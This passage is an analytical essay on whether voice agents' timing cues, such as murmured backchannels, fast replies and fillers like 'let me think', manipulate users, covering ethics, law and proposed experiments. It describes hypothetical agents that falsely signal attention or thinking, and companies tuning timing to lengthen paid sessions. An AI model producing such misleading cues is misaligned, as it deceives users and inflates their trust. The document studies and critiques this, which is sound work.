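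If a company randomly gave some users a faster or more attentive version of the same agent, a later increase in their minutes of use or return visits would support the claim that tuning timing can increase use, even if the reason remained unclear. Comparing use before and after an agent becomes full-duplex would be less convincing. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice mode to GPT-Live in July 2026, the answers improved along with the timing, and many people probably tried it because it was new. None of the studies described here makes even a before-and-after comparison. The trial by Fang and colleagues and OpenAI's analysis of its platform both took place while ChatGPT still waited for users to stop talking.

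## When does well-timed responsiveness count as exploitation?

A voice agent that murmurs "mhmm" as its user finishes a sentence is responding to her. If people have a detector for things that respond to them, its response to such an agent is accurate. Unlike an oystercatcher that mistakes a giant artificial egg for a real one, the user is right that something is reacting to what she does. To fool the detector, an agent would have to play recorded murmurs that only happened to fit her pauses.

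Any mistake comes in the next step, when the user goes from "it responds to me" to "it understands me" or "it cares about me". An agent's words can show understanding, and the user can often judge whether they do. The speed of its reply is much weaker evidence, because a machine can reply quickly without the attention a person would need. Timing is even weaker evidence of care, since an agent built to sell the user things could have exactly the same timing as one built to look after her.

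So a designer who relies only on the true impression that the agent is responding does nothing suspect. The objection must be that the designer uses this impression to produce beliefs or feelings it doesn't justify, or to get something from the user. Philosophers writing about manipulation have tried to work out when such influence is wrong.

### Four tests

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several rival definitions and gives counterexamples to most of them. It also reports Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, a definition matters less than identifying which feature of an influence makes people object and asking whether that feature is a problem. At least four such features could matter for timing.

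One possible test is whether the influence bypasses deliberation. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal messages as popularly imagined. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Timing can fit that definition. In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, a one-second delay that students didn't notice made some of them more anxious. But the definition excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative even though people notice them. If the test is widened to cover any influence that gives people no good reasons, dressing up for a job interview also counts as manipulative.

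One test for exploitation is whether the influence creates a false belief. Some philosophers widen this test to include emotions that don't suit the situation. The wider test matters here because a user can know she is talking to software and still feel heard. If the agent registered what she said and its answer fits, feeling heard is probably no more of an error than feeling understood by a good novel. But if it made listening sounds without following what she said, the feeling is as faulty as a false belief would be.

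The influence might work against the user's interests. Harm makes manipulation worse, but few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. Philosophers still argue about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate, even if the operation is the right choice.

Finally, the designer might have selected the influence for its effect. On some accounts, a manipulator must intend to lead people astray, so a program that tries many settings and keeps the one with the longest sessions wouldn't manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a nearly identical case. One answer, based on work by Michael Klenk, is that people manipulate others when they don't care whether their influence gives others any good reason to respond as they do. On this view, a company could manipulate people without wanting to mislead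 them if it kept the setting that made them talk longer and never asked why they did.

### Three cases

Suppose a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking doctor talk through a translation service, and the provider cuts its delay from 3 seconds to 0.8. The patient may now find the doctor warmer without knowing why, so the influence is hidden. But the shorter delay probably makes her beliefs more accurate. With the long delay, she might have thought the doctor was inattentive, as callers on a slow line thought of each other. Both also want a quicker conversation, which is why the provider cut the delay. Even if this is manipulation, it is hard to see what is wrong with it, so hidden influence alone can't be enough for exploitation.

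The case changes if responding faster makes the translation less accurate. A service that starts translating before the end of a sentence sometimes has to guess the rest. If its wrong guesses sound as fluent as its correct ones, the patient may trust a mistranslated dose. The fault then is that the service hides its guesses, and the provider could address this by having it announce corrections.

Suppose a companion app charges 20 cents a minute, and the company tests two backchannel thresholds on random groups of users. In this invented example, people talk for 12 minutes a night with the version that murmurs more and 10 with the other, so the company keeps the first. Users can hear the murmurs, but they can't tell that the company chose this rate because it made people talk longer.

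Each user now pays about $12 more a month. Whether that is against a user's interests depends on what the extra two minutes were worth to her. She may have told a story better, as people did with attentive listeners in the experiments by Bavelas and colleagues. Or she may have kept talking because of the agent's murmurs and regretted it when the bill came. The company can't tell from session length which of these happened.

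Whether she is deceived depends on how reliably the murmurs indicate that the agent is following her. In *DuplexAct*, what the most frequent backchanneller said next fitted its backchannel less than half the time. A company that used such a model would be charging her partly for a false impression that the model was following her. If what the agent said next regularly showed that it had followed her, the remaining objections would be to the company's motive and what it charged her.

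Changing the price helps to separate these objections. Suppose the app charged a flat fee, and the company chose the same threshold because users said it made talking easier. The agent would sound the same and any false impression would remain, but the company would no longer earn more from each extra minute of conversation. That seems better, though still blameworthy if the company had noticed that the murmurs often meant nothing.

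The last case is an agent that says "Hmm, let me think about that" to fill a four-second wait. This is close enough to the truth if a larger model is working through the question, but false if the request is waiting in a queue behind other customers. The user can't hear the difference. She may credit the agent with thinking, as people did with Tan and colleagues' delayed text chatbot, although Maslych and colleagues found no clear gain in perceived competence from spoken fillers.

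The harm would usually be trivial, but it could be serious if the user approved a payment because the answer seemed carefully considered. The agent could fill the same silence honestly by saying "One moment, the system is slow." If a company rejected that wording because people trusted "let me think" more, it would be choosing the filler for the false belief it creates. That would be the clearest exploitation among these cases, though perhaps the least harmful.

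A reasonable working standard is that timing exploits users when it leads them to wrongly infer or feel something, the error leaves them worse off, and the designer either keeps the timing because of that error or doesn't care whether it happens. By this standard, the fast translation service isn't exploitative. The companion app would count as exploitative only if its murmurs mislead people or keep them talking longer than they would want to on reflection.

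### Does it help to know that the partner is a machine?

In the companion and filler cases, the user knows she is talking to software. The "computers are social actors" experiments seemed to show that this knowledge doesn't cancel the social response. If it did, there would be little to exploit. *Talking body* describes experiments in which people preferred computers that flattered them, and thought better of a computer labelled a teammate. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* reports that people also preferred computers that praised other computers to computers that praised themselves.

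Nass and colleagues (1994) tested whether people are polite to computers, in an experiment described in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and then praised its own performance as a tutor. Ten students rated the session on the same computer, and ten on an identical computer in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to be kinder about an interviewer when the interviewer is the one asking, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way. It had no voice or face and never called itself "I", so they had very little reason to think of it as a person.

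Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, most of them in their early twenties. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. With a sample that size, the result makes an effect close to the original very unlikely, though the study could have missed a small one. She concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. If so, the response to voice agents should fade too, which would be hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's idea that our old brains can't adapt in a generation.

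But the novelty explanation fits earlier results only awkwardly, because it has to treat a text chatbot as familiar technology in 2003 and a talking navigation system as new in 2005. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume all computers are connected. The ratings are consistent with this, since both groups in 2022 scored the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994, but the 2022 participants may also just have liked the lesson.

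*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. However, *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. This difference is compatible with a weaker social response to robots.

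The 1994 and 2022 experiments don't test disclosure, because no participant thought the computer was a person. To test it for a voice agent, researchers would have to tell a random half of users what triggers its murmurs, then see whether those users felt less heard or trusted it less. None of the experiments described here did that. The nearest evidence is that when Koudenburg and colleagues studied video calls, a message about connection problems didn't restore people's sense of unity.

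Even if users still felt heard by an agent after disclosure, they might stop treating that feeling as a reason to believe its advice. Similarly, someone who knows she is on a bad phone line can feel uncomfortable without concluding that her friend is cross with her. Disclosure could therefore protect users from misplaced trust, but it might do less to prevent attachment, which could grow from feeling heard.

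The content of the disclosure matters too. Most users of voice agents already know they are talking to an AI, but they may still infer from its responses that it understands them. To address that inference, a company would have to explain, for instance, that the agent murmurs when it predicts a suitable pause, whether or not it has followed what the user is saying.

### What users gain

Every voice agent replies after some delay, so designers can't avoid influencing people through timing. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer people towards a better one) make a similar argument when they point out that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply. A passenger in a packed subway car can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out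 of the car just before the doors close. Likewise, designers' reasons for choosing a particular delay still matter, even though they have to choose one.

Many of those reasons are good. A blind user can't see a loading icon, so an audible "let me check" may be her only sign that the agent heard her. Someone who stammers or is speaking a second language suffers most from an agent that treats every pause as the end of a turn. GPT-Live-1 interrupted language learners far less than earlier systems did. Without better timing, these users may not be able to use a voice agent at all.

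Well-timed responses that fit what the user has just said might also help her explain a problem more clearly. Comfort is another benefit, especially for socially anxious users, and it would be perverse to make an agent deliberately awkward to remind them that it is a machine.

Philosophers have also defended this kind of influence. Shlomo Cohen counts many harmless things people do to put each other at ease as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Sarah Buss argues that a person who values her autonomy wouldn't reject all such influence, since it is common in courtship. A well-timed "mhmm" that helps a nervous user talk may be welcome even if its effect on her is non-rational.

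Users' stated preferences also matter. The people who preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older voice mode are the best judges of whether their short conversations were pleasant. But OpenAI doesn't report asking them whether they would accept an agent that made them more trusting of wrong answers or kept them talking longer than they intended. A preference is better evidence of consent if users know how the timing affects them and can turn it off.

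These benefits justify murmurs that give the user accurate information, pauses that let her finish, and replies that come when she needs them, but not extra murmurs whose only measured benefit is a longer session.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a), which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that significant harm must be reasonably likely. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it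 interprets the ban.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company needn't have set out to distort anyone's behavior. But the technique must still be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" to mean techniques designed to influence, alter or control behavior, or that objectively aim to do so, and that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. A murmur that a model picked up from recorded conversations looks much more incidental than a threshold that a company kept because it lengthened paid calls.

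The Commission's example of a purposefully manipulative technique is background audio or images that change people's mood and so influence what they do. A voice agent's murmured "mhmm" is similar in that it can also change how someone feels without telling them anything. The Commission's example of deception is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative, which is much more clearly false than "mhmm".

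Harm is the harder threshold to meet. Two extra minutes on a call is not significant harm. A large payment made on bad advice or months of emotional reliance might be, but none of the experiments described here shows that timing alone causes either. Article 5(1)(b) has the same harm threshold. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it isn't obvious that loneliness would count. On present evidence, ordinary tuning of a voice agent's timing probably falls outside both bans.

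Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The table shows the wording in four of these laws that comes closest to addressing timing. All four provisions protect only minors.

| Law | Closest wording | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Operators must assess risks from a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" | 1 July 2027 |
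| Washington, HB 2225 | No "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | No "variable rewards or affirmations" to reinforce behavior or maximize engagement | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, Chatbot Safety Act | No "optimizing a response" that simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports | 2027 |

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, lists Washington's eight examples of manipulative techniques, such as excessive praise and reminders to come back for emotional support. All eight concern what a chatbot communicates, and none mentions timing. But the law introduces the examples with the word "including", so a court could extend the list to timing. Someone would then have to show that the timing caused or prolonged the emotional relationship, which no study has yet done.

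Under Oregon's wording, a lawyer could argue, more inventively, that murmurs count as affirmations and that their irregular timing counts as variable. The operator would still have to be using the murmurs to reinforce behavior or maximize engagement, so its records would matter more than what users hear. If the operator tested thresholds and chose the one with the longest sessions, that would be strong evidence, but choosing the one with the fewest interruptions would help the defence. Colorado's term "optimizing" describes tuning well, but a murmur simulates attention, not emotional dependence.

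California's Adam's Law is the newest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. It replaces the rules for minors in the state's 2025 law, SB 243. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is capable of emotion, or that it understands the child because of a special relationship. This requirement covers explicit claims to care about or understand the child, but a well-timed "oh no" can suggest much the same things without stating them.

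An operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers the chatbot's whole design, so it could include timing. A switch to full-duplex conversation would probably count as a substantial modification, but a small change to a backchannel threshold might not. Emotional harm counts under the law only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. The law defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choices, whether or not the effect is intended, but this definition matters only where another provision uses the term.

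The law's time limits may do more, because nobody has to prove what kept a child talking or what the company intended. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

Most of these laws wouldn't cover the translation service, because it doesn't sustain a relationship with anyone. They also wouldn't cover a filler on a bank's telephone line, because they exempt customer service in most circumstances. How they apply to smart speakers is less clear. Gluck shows that Oregon exempts all stand-alone voice assistants, while California's SB 243 and the Washington law exempt them only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A company that made its speaker murmur sympathetically could therefore weaken its claim to the exemption in those two states.

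The companion app would fall under all four laws if it remembers its users and holds personal conversations with them. But the laws would do little to stop it from prolonging calls with an adult who pays by the minute. Tobey and colleagues report that all twelve states require the operator to tell her that she is talking to an AI, and to refer her to help if she mentions suicide or self-harm. In Washington, the app will have to repeat the disclosure every three hours, and she will spend $36 in that time.

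## What evaluations could detect exploitation through timing?

Suppose a user tells her voice agent, "I don't really need my friends now that I have you." Before she has finished, the agent murmurs "yeah," which sounds like agreement. It then suggests that she call one of her friends. That is good advice, and an evaluator who read only the suggestion would give the agent a perfect score.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live may have this weakness. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the new models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode on several risks, including emotional reliance. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

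| Emotional-reliance test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Production prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

OpenAI first reported a test of this kind for its text models, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That test's score was the share of responses in which a grading model found nothing that broke OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. If the GPT-Live scores work the same way, 0.91 means about 9 responses in 100 broke the policies. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because OpenAI chose hard prompts for the test.

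OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts as text based on its safety policies, converted them to speech and played them to the models. The production prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated responses and graded them. GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on the synthetic prompts and slightly worse on the production prompts, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant.

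OpenAI built the production set from cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not responded ideally. This should favour any new model, because the cases were selected for the old model's mistakes. The lack of improvement is therefore somewhat more worrying than it would appear from the numbers alone. OpenAI notes that failures in this set can be subtler and less severe, but also that the set includes longer conversations and more ambiguous situations, where one would expect dependence to show.

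Neither test appears to have graded timing. The system card reports no measure of latency, backchannels or mirroring. It describes grading a response to a prompt, whereas a backchannel comes while the user is still talking. Even if backchannels had been included, the grader would have been checking for forbidden content, and "mhmm" has almost no content. The scores are therefore evidence about what GPT-Live says to someone who sounds dependent on it, but not about whether its timing helps to make people dependent.

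OpenAI also had internal and external testers try to provoke bad behavior, including emotional reliance, scams and manipulation. They could have noticed if the agent murmured agreement with something harmful. But if good timing makes people accept a little more bad advice, no single tester would notice. The effect would show up only in a comparison of many people using agents with different timing.

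### Murmurs missing from the record

Monitoring after launch could provide such a comparison. OpenAI promised "longer-term measurement and post-launch monitoring focused on emotional reliance" when it released GPT-Live. Whether the monitoring could detect an effect of timing depends on what OpenAI records.

According to Uberti and Malkani, parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work with separate turns, so a server has to divide each continuous conversation into messages. They write that a brief "mm hmm" from the agent while the user is talking "should not necessarily become its own message". The app shows a provisional version that can change as more speech arrives, but the analytics system needs a final transcript.

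Leaving murmurs like "mm hmm" out of a transcript makes it easier to read but less useful for studying the conversation. If one agent murmurs six times during a user's story and another stays silent, and both then give the same answer, their transcripts could be identical. An analyst who found that users of the first agent became more dependent couldn't use those transcripts to connect the dependence to the murmurs.

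The server uses timing signals to work out who is speaking, so the necessary data exist at least briefly. A useful log would record the start and end of every sound from either side, and the settings that controlled the agent's timing. It should also record when each sound played on the user's device, because the system sometimes stretches audio to cover a network delay. The log wouldn't need to contain any words, so it would be less intrusive than a transcript.

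### What other tests measure

Google's published tests have a similar gap. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists safety policies on six kinds of content, from hate speech to unsound medical advice, but no test of emotional reliance or timing. For the most severe risks, Google relies on its evaluation of a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reasons that a less capable one is unlikely to be more dangerous. That reasoning makes sense for most dangerous skills but is less convincing for manipulation, because a less capable model with better timing could conceivably influence people more.

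Google DeepMind has also run one of the largest experiments on manipulation by AI, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India either chatted with a model or read information cards about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how far people's beliefs moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether they would then commit to an action or commit money. They also counted the model's manipulative tactics.

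In the experiment, the number of tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. The same could easily be true of timing, so researchers have to measure the effect on people rather than count an agent's murmurs. The experiment used typed chat, but in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google DeepMind will next study how audio, among other things, affects manipulation.

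A smaller experiment, reported in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), has already used speech. A model that argued aloud with 24 people persuaded them more than a control conversation did. However, the participants could read a transcript as they talked, and the researchers didn't vary the timing.

Independent benchmarks that use audio mostly test how a model reacts to the user's voice. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same words in different voices or surroundings. For example, a child might ask how to replace a ceiling light bulb. When asked, leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child, but they often answered as if to an adult. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tests whether models give in to users who push a wrong answer, with the user's speech played at half, normal and one and a half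 times normal speed. Holding the words constant and changing one feature of the sound is also the right way to study timing, but researchers would have to change the agent's speech and measure the person's reaction.

*AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy in models that process audio, comes closer to evaluating how the agent itself speaks, but one of its criteria rewards naturalness, on the grounds that a more human-like voice creates "a stronger sense of connection and perceived empathy". A company that tuned its agent to this benchmark would increase the effect that worries critics. Turn-taking benchmarks such as *DuplexAct* likewise score good timing as a skill.

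Tests of companion apps treat influence as a risk, but they examine words rather than timing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which reports the audit of farewells that De Freitas draws on, found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of replies from five apps to users who said goodbye. A sixth app, Flourish, produced none, so companion apps evidently don't need it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for signs of dependence in what users say, such as letting the AI decide whether their feelings are justified. Those signs could be a good outcome measure for a timing experiment if the people or models coding the transcripts don't know which timing each user had.

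An automated judge that works from audio could in principle catch murmurs, such as "yeah", that a transcript leaves out. Ivry and Watanabe's *LALM-as-a-Judge* tests how well audio models judge the safety of spoken conversations. Such a judge might detect a badly timed murmur, but it couldn't show how well-timed ones affect a listener's trust.

### An experiment with wrong advice

Testing for trust inflation requires an agent that is sometimes wrong, and people who have something to lose by believing it. One trial of such an experiment could run like this:

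1. A participant reads about two phone plans and a customer's habits, and chooses the plan she thinks is cheaper for that customer.
2. She explains her choice aloud to a voice agent, which murmurs or stays silent depending on her condition.
3. The agent recommends a plan and gives a one-sentence reason.
4. She makes a final choice, and earns a small bonus if it is right.
5. She says which plan the agent recommended and why.

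The agent advises a participant on 30 problems and gives wrong advice on half of them. Researchers count only the problems where the advice differs from the participant's first choice, because otherwise they can't tell whether the participant followed it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this method. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that they don't switch to.

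The agent must use the same words and voice in every condition. A full-duplex model therefore can't talk freely, since it chooses its words and timing together. Instead, the researchers would record the advice and a few murmurs beforehand and let the software decide only when to play them. The voice must stay the same because it can have a large effect of its own. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* describes a model whose most popular voice won 30 percentage points more comparisons than its least popular one. Voice Showdown, which asks users to choose between two spoken replies, starts both at the same moment so that speed can't influence the vote, whereas a timing experiment would vary only the timing.

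The tuned agent murmurs at suitable points in the participant's explanation and replies after whatever delay its developer considers best. The fixed-timing agent never murmurs and always replies after the same delay, which should equal the tuned agent's average so that the two don't also differ in speed. The yoked control agent copies its timing from another person's session. If that person's agent murmured 4 and 9 seconds into her explanation and replied 0.6 seconds after she finished, this participant's agent does the same. The two explanations should be about the same length, or the second murmur might come after the participant has stopped talking.

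The fixed condition adds the no-feedback comparison that the Rapport Agent's timing experiment lacked. If people trust the tuned agent more than the yoked one but no more than the fixed one, only bad timing made a difference. If people trust both the tuned and yoked agents more than the fixed one, the friendly murmurs matter but their timing doesn't. Separating the effects of murmurs and reply speed would take further conditions that each change only one of them.

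Each trial ends with a comprehension check. A badly timed murmur could make a participant lose her train of thought or talk over the start of the advice, and she would be right not to follow advice she hadn't heard properly. If participants in each condition can repeat the advice equally well, better hearing can't explain the difference in trust. But researchers shouldn't simply drop the people who fail the check, because if one kind of timing causes more failures, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

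Researchers also have to check that participants get the intended timing. Tan and colleagues excluded participants whose median wait was more than 20% longer than planned. That allows an extra 4 seconds on a planned wait of 20 seconds, but only 80 milliseconds on one of 0.4 seconds, and an ordinary home connection could easily add more delay than that. For fast replies, it would be safer to play recordings stored on the participant's device. Assignment can also go wrong, as in *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration*, where people who replaced no-shows took their slots without a new random draw. Assigning each person when their session starts avoids this.

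Participants shouldn't learn whether each answer was right until the end. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback did not adjust their reliance to how helpful the assistant had been, while those in an earlier experiment, who did get feedback, adjusted as they went along. Withholding feedback therefore stops people from discovering that the agent is wrong half the time. Many real users get no feedback either, since someone who follows advice about her manager may never find out whether it was good. A version with feedback could show whether experience corrects any effect of timing.

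Two additions would make the results more useful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a 199-person study of a chatbot's warmth, let participants check the chatbot's answers. A similar button for checking the phone plans would show whether good timing makes people check less. Some participants could also get an explanation of how the agent times its murmurs. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), pointing out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation cut the shift in people's beliefs from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. But a warning might just make people suspicious of everything, so researchers would need to test whether it also stops them from following good advice.

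Ethically, no participant should lose anything that matters. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't defend causing real harm to measure it, and they ended their study with an explanatory video and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood it. Tests involving a few cents or a phone plan stay within that limit, but they may not show how people behave with a payment or a medical decision.

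### Calculating trust inflation

An example with invented numbers shows how to interpret the results. Sensitivity measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the criterion measures how readily they accept advice, right or wrong.

| | Fixed timing | Tuned timing |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 35% | 55% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.23 | 0.91 |
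| Criterion (c) | −0.23 | −0.58 |

These two measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate someone's ability to notice a signal from her willingness to say that she has. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice by treating accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. If H and F are the two acceptance rates, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

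The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below. With fixed timing, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(35%) is −0.39, so d′ is 1.23 and c is −0.23. With tuned timing, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(55%) is 0.13, so d′ is 0.91 and c is −0.58. A d′ of 0 would mean people couldn't tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

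In this example, tuned timing makes people readier to accept any advice, which is the simplest form of trust inflation, and worse at telling good advice from bad. If only their readiness to accept advice (the criterion) had changed, they would have accepted 88% of the right advice and 49% of the wrong advice. The loss of sensitivity suggests a different mechanism, such as a quick, smooth exchange that leaves people less time to think.

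Measuring only how often people follow the agent would hide this. If the agent's advice were right 80% of the time, people who heard the tuned timing would accept 79% of it (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 55%), and people who heard the fixed timing would accept 71%. The first group's trust would seem almost perfectly matched to the agent's accuracy, even though they would accept more than half of its wrong advice.

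Whether users end up worse off depends on how often the agent is wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, tuned timing makes people accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones out of every 100. The extra right answers outnumber the extra wrong ones if the agent is more accurate than that, and the reverse holds if it is less accurate. So tuned timing could increase trust for a bad reason and still leave most users of a very accurate agent better off, unless its rare mistakes do serious harm.

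By the definition in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Since the timing here is unrelated to accuracy, any extra trust it produced would be unwarranted, even where that trust helped. According to the paper, researchers typically test for appropriate trust by varying a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. This experiment could do so by giving some people an agent that is wrong less often. If the lower error rate did not increase reliance but timing clearly affected it, that would suggest exploitation.

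d′ can't be calculated directly for a person who accepts all ten pieces of correct advice, because z is infinite for a rate of 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. Ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%, which gives a z of 1.69.

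### How many people would it take?

The number of judgements needed in each condition follows from the two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If people accept 35% of wrong advice with fixed timing and 55% with tuned timing, n is about 94. If tuned timing raises the rate only to 40%, n is about 1,470, because a difference one quarter as large needs roughly 16 times as many judgements. Showing that acceptance of wrong advice rose more than acceptance of right advice, as in the example, would take about 270 judgements of each kind.

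The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but one person's judgements tend to be similar because some people are more trusting than others. If each participant gives ten usable judgements of wrong advice, and the correlation between them is 0.2, researchers need 2.8 times as many judgements (1 + 9 × 0.2). That means 27 people in each condition for the large effect and 412 for the small one.

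An experiment of this size is inexpensive. At OpenAI's price of $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, a 40-minute session costs $2, and paying the participant $12 an hour adds $8. With three conditions, the small version would cost about $800 and the large one about $12,000, excluding staff and software. Lack of interest, more than cost, is probably why no one has measured trust inflation from timing.

A null result would rule out more in a larger experiment. With 94 independent judgements in each condition, a five-point effect would still be quite possible. With 1,470 per condition and equal acceptance rates, the result would rule out effects of more than about 3.5 points in either direction, at least for phone plans. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulation differed between topics and between countries, so the same result may not hold for health advice or among people who expect quicker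 answers.

### Varying the delay in small steps

The advice experiment can show that one kind of timing increases trust, but not why. A dose-response experiment would measure trust at many delays, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 seconds. Half of these are shorter than any delay Maslych and colleagues tested. A steep drop in trust near the edge of what listeners expect would point to a contingency detector.

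A more direct test of the detector could compare an agent that always answers after 0.8 seconds with one whose delay varies from 0.2 to 1.4 seconds but has the same average. If people trust the predictable agent more, average speed can't be the reason. They might find the predictable agent less annoying, though, so participants would also need to rate how annoying each agent was.

The main confound is that a longer delay gives people more time to think. To equalise thinking time, the researchers could accept a final choice only after, say, 15 seconds had passed since the participant stopped talking, however soon the agent replied. They should also give each person only one delay, because people who experience several will compare them, but this requires more participants. Six groups of 412 people would cost about $25,000 at the prices above, though fitting a curve through all six groups would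 need fewer people than comparing each pair.

The ethical concerns are minor because the sessions are short and the stakes are low. If trust stayed the same for delays between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds, developers' competition to respond fractions of a second faster would probably not be inflating trust. Murmurs could still affect trust, because they come before the delay starts.

### Before and after preference training

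Testing whether tuning makes the problem worse requires comparing versions of the same model. A developer could keep a copy from before preference training, train one version on what users like and another on getting tasks right, and run the advice experiment on all three.

Preference training also changes what a model says and how warmly it says it, so comparing the versions in free conversation wouldn't isolate the effect of timing. The researchers could first let each version talk with people and measure how often it murmurs, how long it waits and how often it interrupts. They could then apply each version's timing to the same recorded words, as in the main experiment. Simulated users would be enough for the first step if they talk and pause realistically, but the second step needs people because simulated users can't feel heard.

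The experiment costs little for a company that already saves copies of its models during training. Outsiders can't run it without the company's cooperation, which is a bigger obstacle than money. They could partly get around this with an open-weight model and a threshold like the one Züfle and colleagues built. They would repeatedly keep the setting that users prefer and test whether trust in wrong advice rises over successive rounds.

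Researchers should optimise only for goals that companies might plausibly use. Training an agent to maximise acceptance of wrong advice would show how bad the problem could get, but it would also create a tool for fraud. If preference training left the agent's timing unchanged, the fourth link would not hold for that model and that group of raters. If it changed the timing but not people's trust, tuning would be affecting something harmless, such as how pleasant the agent is.

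### Weeks of use, then withdrawal

Attachment takes longer to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same agent with either tuned or fixed timing for at least four weeks, and measure loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence before, during and after. They should compare all participants by assigned group, as in the revised analysis by Fang and colleagues, because adjusting for how much people use the agent would hide any harm that tuned timing does by making them talk more.

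A company could run a randomized trial of timing more easily than a university because it already has the users. If tuned timing is the default, the company could also avoid much of the ethical difficulty, since giving a random group plainer timing doesn't expose anyone to extra risk from tuning. But the plainer agent still has to be usable, or people will leave and those who stay in each group will no longer be comparable. Participants would also need a way to get help, and someone independent should be able to stop the trial. Including the people most likely to become dependent would be the hardest to justify, even though they are the most important to study.

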